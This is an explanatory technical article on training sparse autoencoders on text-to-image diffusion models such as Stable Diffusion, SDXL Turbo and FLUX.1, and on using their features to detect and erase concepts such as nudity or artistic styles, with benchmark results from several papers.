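# Sparse autoencoders for text-to-image diffusion models: finding concept features and using them to block sensitive content

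## How a diffusion model turns a prompt into an image, and where content can be blocked

Text-to-image diffusion models, such as the Stable Diffusion and FLUX families, make a picture from a written prompt by starting with random noise and removing it in steps. Developers train these models on enormous collections of images, often scraped from the web, so the models can produce pornography, gore and imitations of artists' styles, sometimes from prompts that don't ask for them.

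One newer way to stop this works on the model's internal activity. At each layer the model computes vectors of numbers, called activations, which a person cannot read directly. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation as a short list of active features, many of which people can name, such as a paw, a brick pattern, or bare skin. A filter could then detect the features for a forbidden concept, or switch them off, while the image is still forming. How well this can work depends on what information exists at each stage of the process.

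### From prompt to pixels

Diffusion models do not process text by themselves (*Redirecting the Flow*, 2026), so a separate text encoder processes the prompt first. It splits a prompt such as "a cat and a bird" into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs one vector per token. Together these vectors form the text embedding. Stable Diffusion uses the text encoder from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions.

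The image side begins as a grid of random numbers, much smaller than the final picture. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, moved the process out of pixel space: an autoencoder compresses each training image into a grid with far fewer positions, and diffusion happens on that compressed image. In training, the developers mix a compressed image $z_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$,

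$$z_t = \alpha_t z_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon,$$

and train the denoising network $\epsilon_\theta$ to work out which noise went in. The network also receives $t$, which sets how noisy the mixture is, and the text embedding $c$ of the image's caption. Training minimises the average of

$$\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) \rVert^2.$$

Generation reverses this process. The network receives pure noise and the embedding of "a cat and a bird", and predicts the noise. A sampling rule removes part of that noise, and the result goes back into the same network. Each pass is a denoising step. The original method took 1,000 steps and later samplers need tens, according to the survey *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Coarse structure forms in the early steps and detail in the later ones (Yeung, Poduval and colleagues, 2026, *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders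 for Interpreting Diffusion Models*), so the same layer holds different information at step 2 and at step 40.

In Stable Diffusion and its larger successor SDXL, the denoising network is a U-Net. Its first half shrinks the grid, a bottleneck processes the grid at its smallest, and the second half enlarges it again. Researchers refer to groups of layers as blocks, with names such as down.2.1 or up.1.1.

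The prompt enters some of these blocks through cross-attention. The layer multiplies the vector at each image position by a learned matrix to get a query, and multiplies each token's vector by two other matrices to get a key and a value. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, it computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,$$

where $d$ is the length of a query. For a single image position, the layer compares the query with every token's key, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and sums the tokens' values with those weights. A position that gives "cat" a weight of 0.9 receives mostly the value vector for "cat". *A-STAR* (2023) plots such weights for a cat and a bird, and they fall on the parts of the image where each animal appears. Stable Diffusion repeats the operation on grids 64, 32, 16 and 8 positions wide, according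 to *Attend-and-Excite* (2023). Self-attention layers in between pass information from one image position to another, so what the text contributed at one spot can spread.

Most newer generators use a transformer instead of a U-Net. *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (2026) lists SD3, FLUX.1, Z-Image, Qwen-Image and Hunyuan-Image among them. These models join text tokens and image patches into one sequence, and every element can attend to every other. *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) points out that the text vectors therefore also pick up information about the emerging image, whereas in a U-Net information passes only from text to image. A blocking method designed for a U-Net's cross-attention blocks therefore has to be applied elsewhere in these models.

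Most multi-step systems also strengthen the prompt's pull with classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022) introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training the developers delete the caption at random for some images, so one network learns to predict noise both with and without a prompt. At each denoising step the sampler obtains both predictions and combines them:

$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t).$$

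At $w = 0$ this is the ordinary prompted prediction. A larger $w$ exaggerates the difference the prompt makes but also makes the images less varied. Some papers write the same rule with a guidance scale $s = 1 + w$.

Guidance matters when editing activations because each step produces two sets of them. Shifting both predictions by the same amount $\Delta$ shifts the result by $\Delta$, while shifting only the prompted prediction by $\Delta$ shifts the result by $(1+w)\Delta$. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) found that adding a feature in both passes of SDXL weakened its effect, so they added it in the prompted pass and subtracted it in the other.

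After the last step, the decoder half of the autoencoder turns the compressed image into pixels in a single pass. A developer can also decode the network's estimate of the image from an earlier step to get a rough preview of what has formed so far.

Distilled models cut this process to between one and four steps. *Adversarial Diffusion Distillation* (Sauer, Lorenz and colleagues, 2023) describes the method behind SDXL Turbo, the subject of much SAE research. A student network starts as a copy of a pretrained diffusion model and learns from two signals. The first is a target that a frozen teacher model produces by denoising a re-noised version of the student's image. The second comes from a discriminator, which learns to tell the student's images from real ones and so pushes the student towards realism. The student needs no guidance when it generates images. Few-step models are still in use.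 For example, *CRAFT* (2026) builds on FLUX.2-klein, a transformer with 9 billion parameters that takes four steps.

An SAE has far more activations to process per image from a guided model with many steps than from a one-step model. The SDXL Turbo blocks that Surkov and colleagues studied work on a 16 × 16 grid, so a one-step image yields 256 activations per block. A layer of the same size in a guided model with 50 steps and two passes per step yields 256 × 50 × 2 = 25,600.

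### Five places to block content

A developer can intervene at five points, and different things are knowable at each:

- In the training data, one can know which images the model learns from, but not what users will later ask for.
- At the prompt, one has the user's exact words and no image.
- At the text embedding, one has the encoder's rendering of those words, which can bring different phrasings of an idea close together, and still no image.
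- In the denoising network, one has the influence of the text together with a half-formed image, position by position and step by step.
- At the finished image, one has the pixels themselves, after the model has done all its work.

There is strong evidence against relying on the prompt to block sensitive content. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) collected 4,703 user-written prompts that seemed likely to produce inappropriate images. An automatic scorer rated only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic, but detectors flagged 39% of the images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated from them. In a separate experiment, the researchers used the prompt "japanese body", which contains nothing for a word filter to block, and more than 75% of the images showed explicit nudity. The average across 50 countries was 35%. The researchers attribute this difference to the web images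 used to train the model.

That suggests cleaning the training data. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 filtered out sexual material, but they used a text encoder that had already been trained without this filtering. Schramowski and colleagues found that the biased associations were reduced but still present. Filtering also has to happen before training, so blocking each new concept this way means retraining the model, which costs too much to be practical for a large one. Schramowski and colleagues also argue that a model needs a learned representation of violence before that representation can be used to steer images away from violent content.

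Their method steers this way inside the guidance formula. At each step, it makes a third noise prediction from a text listing unwanted content and pushes the result away from that prediction. At the strongest setting, the share of images flagged fell from 39% to 9%, about the detectors' false-alarm rate. Other methods that act inside the denoising network retrain it or rewrite some of its weights, while SAE methods read or change its activations and leave the weights alone. SEOT works one stage earlier, removing unwanted content from the text embedding.

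Stable Diffusion also shipped with an image classifier that withholds finished pictures it classifies as unsafe. Schramowski and colleagues noticed that a public website running the model appeared to have turned the classifier off. SAE filters can also be disabled. Cywiński and Deja (2025), whose *SAeUron* uses an SAE to erase concepts, concede that anyone with direct access to the model could easily remove the block. Such a filter suits a company that runs the model on its own servers, but it offers little protection once the weights are public.

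### Superposition, and why activations need rewriting

The denoising network offers the richest information of the five, but that information is also the hardest to read. An activation in the SDXL Turbo blocks has 1,280 numbers, and a single number often responds to several unrelated concepts. Surkov and colleagues give this property, called polysemanticity, as a reason why activations are hard to interpret directly. It also makes a filter harder to build, because a high value in one position doesn't reliably indicate a single concept such as blood.

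The usual explanation is superposition. On this hypothesis a network represents many more concepts than an activation has numbers, by giving each concept a direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap. Two numbers are enough to show the idea. Put three concepts at 120 degrees to one another:

- cat: (0, 1)
- bird: (−0.87, −0.5)
- fence: (0.87, −0.5)

The first number changes for both bird and fence, and the second for all three concepts, so each number is polysemantic. We can still read the concepts by taking the dot product of the activation with each concept's direction. When only the cat is present, the readings for cat, bird and fence are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. When cat and bird are both present, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, which are weaker but still correct. When all three are present, the vectors cancel, so every reading is 0.

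Overlapping directions therefore work only while few concepts are active at once. An SAE relies on the same assumption. It learns many directions and represents each activation using a small fraction of them. The best SAEs of Surkov and colleagues have 5,120 features for those 1,280 numbers and use 160 at a time.

The toy example also hints at a problem filters have. Subtracting only the cat direction from an activation raises the readings for bird and fence by 0.5 each.

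### The standard tests

Concept erasure means stopping a model from generating a chosen concept while keeping the rest; papers also call it unlearning. Its most systematic test comes from Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *UnlearnCanvas*. They took 20 photographs of each of 20 kinds of object and had a commercial service repaint every one in 60 styles. They then trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 further on the results, so that it can draw any of the objects in any of the styles, and trained classifiers to recognise both. The test uses 50 of the styles and holds ten back. After an erasure method has removed one style or object, the model generates images and the classifiers produce three scores:

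- Unlearning accuracy (UA) is the share of images prompted for the erased concept in which the classifier no longer finds it.
- In-domain retain accuracy (IRA) is the share of images prompted for other concepts of the same kind that the classifier still recognises. After the erasure of one style, these are the other styles.
- Cross-domain retain accuracy (CRA) is the same share for concepts of the other kind, here the objects.

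In a made-up example, a developer erases the Van Gogh style and generates 100 images with Van Gogh prompts, plus ten for each of the 49 other styles. The classifier still labels 8 of the 100 as Van Gogh, so UA is 92%. It labels 441 of the other 490 with the right style, so IRA is 90%. Two useless models are helpful comparisons. One outputs only noise, which the classifier always labels "Mosaic", and the other is the original model with nothing erased.

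| Model | Van Gogh still found | UA | Other styles recognised | IRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable erasure | 8 of 100 | 92% | 441 of 490 | 90% |
| Pure noise | 0 of 100 | 100% | 10 of 490 | 2% |
| Nothing erased | 98 of 100 | 2% | 480 of 490 | 98% |

Noise gets a perfect UA because it contains no Van Gogh, and the untouched model gets the best IRA because it has lost nothing. Averaging the scores can still favor a model that blocks nothing. If the untouched model also has a CRA of 98%, its three scores average 66%, which is higher than the 62.45% that Cywiński and Deja report on the real benchmark for UCE, a method that rewrites cross-attention weights.

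UCE is closer to the noise end. In style erasure it has a UA of 98.40%, an IRA of 60.22% and a CRA of 47.71%. SEOT leans the other way, with a UA of 56.90% and an IRA of 94.68%. Noise can also fail on UA if it resembles the target. ESD, which retrains a model to steer away from a concept, tends to leave behind shapes like waves and trees, and when Zhang and colleagues used it to erase "Sea", the classifier still labelled the images as sea.

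The usual test for sensitive content is I2P (inappropriate image prompts), a set of 4,703 prompts from Schramowski and colleagues that covers hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. Researchers studying nudity pair it with NudeNet, a detector that finds exposed body parts and gives each a confidence score. Their counts aren't directly comparable because they use NudeNet differently. Schramowski and colleagues counted only exposed genitalia, whereas Cywiński and Deja count eight categories, including feet and armpits, wherever the confidence is at least 0.6, and report 743 detections for unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4.

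Two further scores track general quality. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) passes a set of generated images and a set of reference images through an image-recognition network, and compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the outputs:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right),$$

with $r$ for reference and $g$ for generated. Lower is better. CLIPScore is the cosine similarity between CLIP's vector for an image and its vector for the prompt, often multiplied by 100, and higher is better. For unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4, Cywiński and Deja report an FID of 14.04 and a CLIPScore of 31.34 on 30,000 captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. FID depends on the reference images, so the values between 54 and 182 that Zhang and colleagues report on UnlearnCanvas belong to a different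 scale. Both scores also describe a whole set of images, and damage confined to one rare subject may barely move them.

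## Training a sparse autoencoder on a diffusion model

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which turns an activation into a long list of numbers, one for each feature and almost all zero, and a decoder, which turns that list back into an activation. Training adjusts both parts until the rebuilt activation is close to the original. Nobody labels the features in advance. Training finds directions that let the decoder rebuild activations accurately, and people work out afterwards what those directions stand for.

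### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

For an activation $x$ with $d$ numbers and an SAE with $n$ features, Surkov and colleagues compute

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}})\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ gives each feature a score. TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU does the same to any negative score that remains. The two vectors $b$ are offsets that the SAE learns. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the feature direction $f_i$, so the rebuilt activation is a weighted sum of a few directions:

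$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{pre}} + \sum_i z_i f_i.$$

Training rescales every direction to length 1, so $z_i$ alone shows how much feature $i$ contributes.

The main term of the loss is the squared error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$. The number of active features also has to be limited. An SAE usually has several times more features than the activation has dimensions, so if it could use them all at once, it could reconstruct any activation without learning meaningful features. Earlier SAEs added a penalty on the sum of the $z_i$, which took trial and error to produce the desired number of active features, while TopK sets that number directly.

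The cat, bird and fence directions from the superposition example can illustrate TopK. Suppose an SAE uses those three directions for both encoding and decoding, has no offsets and keeps one feature ($k = 1$). An activation that combines a cat at strength 1 with a bird at 0.6 is (−0.52, 0.7). The scores are 0.7 for cat, 0.1 for bird and −0.8 for fence. TopK keeps only the cat score, so the SAE reconstructs the activation as (0, 0.7). Information about the bird remains only in the error, (−0.52, 0).

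With a fixed $k$, a patch of blank sky gets as many features as a patch of a face. Cywiński and Deja therefore train with BatchTopK, which keeps the $B \times k$ highest scores across a batch of $B$ activations. With $k = 32$ and 256 positions per image, images average 8,192 active features but range from 5,103 to 11,276. Detailed areas get more features than plain backgrounds. After training, they return to a fixed $k$. Because small background objects get fewer features during training, the SAE may describe them poorly, which is worth checking before using it in a filter.

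TopK has a side effect. A feature that never reaches the top $k$ contributes nothing to $\hat{x}$, so training has no signal with which to improve it. Both teams call a feature dead if it has stayed at zero for 10 million training examples. To revive such features they add an auxiliary loss, which measures how well the strongest $k_{\text{aux}}$ dead features could rebuild the activation on their own:

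$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert x - \hat{x}_{\text{aux}} \rVert^2, \qquad \alpha = \tfrac{1}{32}.$$

Surkov and colleagues set $k_{\text{aux}}$ to 256 and found no dead features at the end of training. One of the two SAEs that Cywiński and Deja trained still had some dead features.

### Training examples, data and cost

Each position on the image grid is one training example. The SAE processes each position separately and isn't given its location in the image or what its neighbours contain. The activations still carry some of this information. Surkov and colleagues trained simple classifiers called probes to predict an activation's position from its values, and the probes were right at least 95% of the time in all four blocks. Accordingly, some features respond to particular locations, such as the right-hand side of an image or the lower right of a face.

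Two builds show the range of sizes in use:

| | Surkov and colleagues | Cywiński and Deja |
|---|---|---|
| Image model | SDXL Turbo, one step | Stable Diffusion 1.5, 50 steps |
| Training prompts | 1.5 million web captions | 80 for each of 20 objects, plus versions that name a style |
| Examples per image and block | 256 | 12,800 |
| Blocks | 4 of 11 | 2 |
| Features per SAE | 5,120 | 20,480 |
| Active at once | 160 (3.1%) | 32 on average (0.16%) |

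For SDXL Turbo, 1.5 million prompts with 256 positions each give 384 million activations per block. Each activation has 1,280 numbers, so at two bytes per number, the training data for one block takes almost a terabyte. The SAE itself is small, and even the larger one, with 20,480 features, has about 52 million weights. Cywiński and Deja trained theirs on a single RTX A5000, a workstation graphics card, in about 28 hours for one block and 59 hours for the other. They say storing activations is the harder constraint with large datasets.

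The choice of prompts matters as much as their number. Cywiński and Deja trained one SAE on only 25 of the 50 UnlearnCanvas styles and then tried to erase all 50. Unlearning accuracy was 99.76% for the styles in the training data but 51.00% for the others, for which accuracy on the styles they wanted to keep also fell to 67.38%. An SAE can evidently learn something about concepts missing from its training data, but not enough for a reliable filter. To remove nudity, they trained on 30,000 everyday captions and added the prompts "naked man" and "naked woman" so that the training data would include examples of it.

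### Would single neurons do instead?

If superposition holds, SAE features should be easier to interpret than neurons, the single units inside a network's layers. Surkov and colleagues compared the two and found a modest advantage for features. They took ten images that strongly activate a feature or neuron and measured how alike the images are, using the cosine similarity of their CLIP vectors. The average was between 0.70 and 0.76 for features, depending on the block, and between 0.65 and 0.67 for neurons. Random images scored 0.57.

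They also tested whether features can carry a visual change from one image to another, such as turning a bunny into a pig. SAE features did this better than neurons in eight of nine edit categories. The exception was deleting an object, the most important edit for filtering. A much simpler method, which adds the whole activation from one image and subtracts that of the other, also worked well. An SAE is therefore easier to justify when someone needs to see which concepts an edit affects than when they only need the edit to work.

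### Choosing a block

Surkov and colleagues decided where to put their SAEs by removing the contribution of each of SDXL Turbo's 11 cross-attention blocks in turn and examining the effect on images from five prompts. Four blocks had the largest effect. They trained the SAEs on each block's update (its output minus its input), so the features describe what the block adds to the image rather than what it received.

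The table adds two measurements for SAEs with 5,120 features and $k = 20$. Variance explained is the share of variation in the activations that the SAE reconstructs. The last column gives the average change per pixel, out of a maximum of 765, when the reconstructed update replaces the real one.

| Block | Effect of removing it | Variance explained | Change in the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 ("composition") | Different layout, object sizes and framing | 78.8% | 56.4 |
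| mid.0 | Subtle and hard to describe | 66.5% | 37.3 |
| up.0.0 ("detail") | Fewer local details | 70.6% | 35.7 |
| up.0.1 ("style") | Most colours and textures disappear | 74.2% | 30.3 |

The SAE on the composition block explains the most variance but also changes the image most, because even a small layout error moves whole objects, whereas a larger texture error may be barely visible. Variance explained is therefore a poor measure of how much an SAE's errors affect the image.

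The blocks' names fit the results of other tests fairly well. In the editing experiments, the features that best separated the two images came mostly from the style block when the edit concerned colour, material, background or style, and mostly from the detail block for other edits. Few came from the composition block, which surprised the researchers because switching on its features by hand had such visible effects.

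Cywiński and Deja ran the same kind of test on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and chose up.1.1 for objects and up.1.2 for styles. (Block names are specific to each model, so up.1.1 here is unrelated to up.0.1 in SDXL Turbo.) Removing up.1.2 almost completely eliminated the style. Removing up.1.1 damaged the objects more than removing any other block did, but they remained visible. Other blocks must therefore contribute to objects too, and an SAE attached to one block can't detect or remove the contributions of the others.

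### Choosing the denoising steps

Running an image model for 50 steps to collect activations takes a lot of compute, so it would help if an SAE trained on one step also worked on others. Surkov and colleagues tested their one-step SAEs on 100 images from SDXL Turbo running for four steps and from the original SDXL running for 20. Variance explained stayed high throughout, and after the first few steps the set of active features changed little from one step to the next. Switching on features such as tiger stripes also had the expected effect in SDXL. However, SDXL Turbo began as a copy of a pretrained model of the same design, so these results are little evidence about whether an SAE would work across unrelated models.

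Steps can play different roles even when the set of features is stable. In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) used 200,000 prompts and Stable Diffusion 1.4 to train a separate SAE for each combination of three blocks, three points in the process and the two guidance passes. They then asked how early the SAE features reveal where things will be in the finished image.

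The active features roughly predicted the final image's layout from the very first step. After linking features to objects, the researchers marked the positions whose active features matched a noun in the prompt, and compared that region with the object's place in the final image. The score was the area shared by the two regions divided by the total area they cover. At the first step it was about 0.26 in the middle block, which for two regions of equal size means that about 41% of each overlaps the other. A preview decoded at that step shows nothing recognisable. By the middle of the process, the layout was mostly settled.

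Tinaz and colleagues also changed the features to see what each stage controls:

- Early on, they could move a bee, a book or a dog into a chosen quarter of the image. Adding a "cartoon" feature at this stage rearranged the scene without making it a cartoon.
- In the middle, the cartoon feature changed the style and left the layout alone. Objects no longer moved. When they tried to shift a large book to the top left, a teacup there turned into a book.
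- At the end, both kinds of change affected only fine texture.

The main demonstrations cover only three objects and three styles, so the boundaries between stages are approximate. Still, the order agrees with Cywiński and Deja's SAEs, where style features became informative later than object features. A filter that starts halfway through generation is probably too late to stop an object from forming, and one that acts only at the start may miss a style.

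The early edits also had to be surprisingly large to work. Tinaz and colleagues suspect that information bypasses the edited block through the unprompted guidance pass and through the U-Net's skip connections, which carry data directly from its first half to its second. If so, the same bypass would weaken edits meant to keep out unwanted content.

Cywiński and Deja use one SAE for all steps. They trained it on 50-step generations, and it still worked on 100-step ones. A single SAE is the simplest to run, and each feature remains the same feature throughout generation. With a separate SAE for each step, feature 1,722 at one step is unrelated to feature 1,722 at the next, so someone has to match features across steps.

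Yeung and colleagues look for a way to have both continuity and timing. They treat the activations at one image position over the whole process as a single training example, which they call a trajectory. In Stable Diffusion 1.5 they sample six of the 50 steps, so a trajectory has 6 × 1,280 = 7,680 numbers. Much of it is repetition, because a linear formula can predict about two thirds of the variance at later steps from the step before. An SAE trained on raw trajectories would spend most of its features on this repetition. They therefore keep the first activation $a_0$ and replace each later one with the part the formula fails to predict,

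$$r_i = a_i - (W_i a_{i-1} + b_i),$$

and train one SAE with 3,840 features on the result. They call it a residualized temporal SAE, or ReSAE. Of its features, 64% act mainly at a single transition between steps, against 4% for an SAE trained on the raw trajectories.

To test whether this timing information is real, they switched the prompt, for instance from a cat to a tiger, at one of four known steps during generation. They then used a linear classifier to predict the step of the switch from the change in the features. The designs below all use about the same number of active features.

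| Design | Switch located (chance 25%) | Located from five features | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| One SAE per step, on the unpredicted parts | 63% | 42% | 44% |
| ReSAE | 45% | 40% | 47% |
| One SAE shared by all steps | 35% | 32% | 53% |
| One SAE on raw trajectories | 31% | 33% | 58% |

When all features are available, designs that explain more variance are worse at locating the switch. ReSAE is less suited to live filtering because its encoder needs the whole trajectory, so its features are available only after the image is finished. It is more useful for studying how a model builds up a forbidden image, although one can still add or subtract its known directions while the model runs.

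### Diffusion transformers

Transformers need their own choice of layer, and their activations can be harder to work with. Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *TIDE*, trained SAEs on all 28 layers of PixArt-α, a diffusion transformer. Their design shares one SAE across all steps but gives it the step number. Before encoding, it rescales and shifts the activation $x$,

$$x_{\text{mod}} = x \cdot (1 + \text{scale}) + \text{shift},$$

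where the scale and shift depend on the step and start from values in the image model itself.

This gave a small improvement. On unseen data, the mean squared error fell from 0.0126 to 0.0102, while the cosine similarity between original and rebuilt activations rose only from 0.962 to 0.964. Training on a random sixteenth of the positions in each image, which takes less compute, improved cosine similarity more, from 0.935 to 0.962 in the ordinary SAE. Huang and colleagues got their activations by adding noise to 80,000 real captioned photographs and running the model once on each, so they did not have to generate any images. Training took 40 hours on eight A100 data-centre GPUs, far more than the Stable Diffusion SAEs needed.

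Yeung and colleagues compared ReSAE with an SAE of this kind on another transformer, DiT-XL/2, and found that both rebuilt the activations about equally well. Using five features, ReSAE located a mid-generation switch 62% of the time, compared with 54% for the other SAE and 33% by chance, so its advantage is not limited to U-Nets.

Standard training fails on FLUX.1, a larger model with 12 billion parameters. In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on FLUX.1 Schnell's residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. More than 99% of the features died, with or without the auxiliary loss. The SAEs still explained over 60% of the variance, because most of the variation in FLUX.1's activations lies along a few dozen directions and a few hundred features were enough to explain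 that much.

Shabalin and colleagues reduced the number of dead features by normalising the activations first. They rotated the activations so that the main directions of variation lined up with the coordinate axes, then divided each coordinate by its standard deviation so that small variations counted as much as large ones. Under 30% of the features then died. Dividing by the standard deviation without the rotation worked about as well.

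Surkov and colleagues instead trained a sparse autoencoder on the update from a single FLUX.1 Schnell layer. They randomly sampled a tenth of the positions from a million prompts, which gave them about 410 million examples, close to the size of their SDXL Turbo dataset. Features learned from one-step Schnell also worked in four-step Schnell and in FLUX.1 Dev, a sibling model run for 25 steps.

Shabalin and colleagues found that switching on an anime feature in FLUX.1 affected the prompt "A cartoon" but not "A person", so a feature may only work when the image is already close to its concept. Steering at all seven steps left visible artefacts, so they steered only the first five. Subtracting features, as a content-blocking filter would, sometimes worked but could remove only small details.

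### What the SAE fails to rebuild

The usual measure of an SAE's error is the fraction of variance unexplained,

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\sum \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation and the sums run over many examples. For the two SAEs of Cywiński and Deja it is 18.1% and 19.8%. Those figures would be acceptable for many purposes. For a safety filter, what matters is whether the forbidden concept is in the missing fifth.

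The average fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) doesn't show whether an SAE has missed a concept or mostly harmless noise. Suppose a concept appears in one activation out of 1,000 and accounts for a tenth of the variance in the activations where it appears. Missing it entirely adds only about 0.01 percentage points to the SAE's FVU. Learning a feature for it would therefore barely reduce the training loss, and a developer who checks only the overall FVU won't notice that it is missing.

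The way the filter edits the image determines what happens to the missing part. Cywiński and Deja change the chosen features, decode them, and then add back the error $x - \hat{x}$. Surkov and colleagues add or subtract feature directions on the original activation, which also leaves the error in place. In the toy example, the SAE captured only the cat, and the bird remained in the error. Switching off the bird feature would change nothing because it is already at zero, so the bird would pass through to the next layer.

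Discarding the error would remove whatever is hidden in it, but would also distort every image, including harmless ones. The table of SDXL Turbo blocks shows the pixel changes caused by discarding the error in one block, with no concept removed. A better approach is to train a probe on the error alone, using images with and without the forbidden concept. If the probe can tell them apart, the SAE has missed part of the concept, and the developer needs more features, a higher $k$ or more training images that show the concept.

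## Matching features to concepts

A trained SAE contains thousands of numbered but unnamed features. A developer can work out what a given feature represents, which helps predict what editing it will affect. To build a filter, the developer usually has to start from a concept, such as nudity, and find the features that represent it. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, calls these the feature-to-concept and concept-to-feature tasks. Naming every feature would not complete the second task, because a concept may be spread over several features or missing from the SAE.

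### Working out what a feature means

Researchers usually start by looking at the images that activate a feature most. Surkov and colleagues ranked images by the feature's average activation over all positions, then looked at examples from the top 5% of images in which the feature was active. Averaging favours large objects, so an image where the feature has strength 1 at half of the 256 positions ranks above one where it has strength 8 at only four.

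A feature's top images often have several things in common, so a heatmap helps narrow down what the feature represents. The SAE gives the feature's strength at each of the 16 × 16 positions. Enlarging this grid to the size of the image and laying it on top shows where the feature is active.

Neither method shows what the feature does to the image. To find out, Surkov and colleagues changed the feature's strength wherever it was already active:

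$$x' = x + \beta\, z_i f_i.$$

Feature $i$ contributes $z_i f_i$ to the rebuilt activation, so $\beta = -1$ removes that contribution. Their examples use values of −6 and 6, which change the activation much more. They also ran the model on an empty prompt with every other feature in the block switched off, to see what the feature produces by itself.

They applied these methods to a picture of a sloth professor in a tuxedo at a barbecue party. One feature in the composition block, down.2.1, was active on the strings of lights, and turning it down removed some of them, but its top images showed many kinds of party decorations. Another was active on the sloth's suit, but its top images showed costumed characters at festivities. Someone who had only the heatmaps would have named these features "lights" and "suit", and would not have expected the other changes an edit made.

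Some features have a clear meaning but are hard to use for controlling the image. In the detail block, up.0.0, the images that most activated one feature showed pavilions, yet changing the feature's strength didn't have the expected effect. Many features in mid.0 also had clear meanings, such as the lower right part of a face, but intervening on them barely changed the image. Such features might still help detect a concept, but they are poor candidates for blocking one.

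The block also affects how much an edit changes the rest of the image. Surkov and colleagues turned features down strongly and measured the average change per pixel, out of a maximum of 765. In the style block, up.0.1, the change was about 125 where the feature was active and 27 where it was not. In the composition block, the figures were 148 and 116, so editing one object there tends to change the whole picture.

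### Captions from a vision-language model

Each block has 5,120 features, too many to inspect by hand, so Surkov and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images, caption them. For each feature, they supplied five images in which it was inactive, a series in which it grew stronger, and the five that activated it most. They also supplied copies of the active images with the inactive areas faded or hidden. The model described the common element in at most 15 words. The captions range from specific ("Eyewear: glasses and sunglasses") to vague ("Concept of containment or organized enclosure").

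The captions were satisfactory only for the composition block, whose features have the most visible effects. For that block, Surkov and colleagues tested them in three ways:

- They compared each caption with the feature's top images, using the cosine similarity of their CLIP vectors. The average was 0.21, against 0.12 for random images and 0.25 for images generated from the captions themselves.
- They compared each caption with the image the feature produced on an empty prompt. The similarity was 0.19, although GPT-4o had not seen those images.
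- They took the 100 prompts closest in meaning to each caption and generated images from them. The feature was active somewhere in 60% of these images, against 6% for random prompts.

The last result matters most for detection because a filter that relied on one captioned feature would, on average, miss about 40% of the images whose prompts match the caption. Some of these misses may come from imprecise captions or from images that don't follow their prompts, so the feature may detect its concept in more than 60% of the images that show it. A developer would still have to measure how often a feature misses its concept.

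Cywiński and Deja also had GPT-4o caption the features they selected for removal, but showed it images of one kind of object at a time. One caption describes "facial features and eyes of the rabbits". Because the images showed only rabbits, GPT-4o could not determine whether the feature is also active on the faces of cats. Including images of similar concepts would make such captions more useful for a filter.

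### RIEBench: moving features between images

The comparison of SAE features with neurons, in which a bunny becomes a pig, comes from RIEBench (representation-based image editing benchmark), which Surkov and colleagues built. It tests whether features can carry one visual property into another image and leave the rest alone. The bunny example has four steps:

1. Generate two images from the same noise, with prompts that differ only in the word "bunny" or "pig".
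2. Use Grounded SAM2, a tool that outlines whatever object a text names, to mark the bunny in one image and the pig in the other.
3. Average each feature over the two marked regions, and rank the features by how much larger a share of the total activation they have in the pig.
4. Generate the bunny image again, adding the highest-ranked features where the pig was and subtracting the lowest-ranked ones where the bunny is.

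Two measurements show how well the edit worked. CLIP similarity between the result and the pig prompt should be high, and LPIPS between the result and the original bunny image should be low. LPIPS uses the internal activity of an image-recognition network to estimate how different two images look. Moving more features, or moving them at greater strength, usually raises both CLIP similarity and LPIPS, so Surkov and colleagues compared methods across many settings.

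The prompts come from PIEBench, an image-editing benchmark, and cover nine kinds of edit, from changing an object to changing the style. Surkov and colleagues checked the first 50 examples of each kind by hand and kept those in which both images and both outlines were correct. That left 296 examples, with between 20 and 47 of each kind.

Surkov and colleagues ranked the 51,200 neurons in each block in a similar way. Neurons and activation steering, a simpler method that moves whole activations, both did worse than SAE features in the same eight categories. For the same amount of change, features gave a closer match to the new prompt.

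SAE features have an advantage over steering because one can move some features and leave others behind. This advantage disappears if one moves every active feature at its normal strength, because they add up to the SAE's reconstruction of the activation. The edit is then steering plus the reconstruction error.

To delete an object, Surkov and colleagues compared it with the background of the same image, then subtracted object features and added background features inside the object's outline. In a common failure, the object reappeared elsewhere in the image because the edit covered only its original position. A filter for sensitive content should therefore act at every position in the image.

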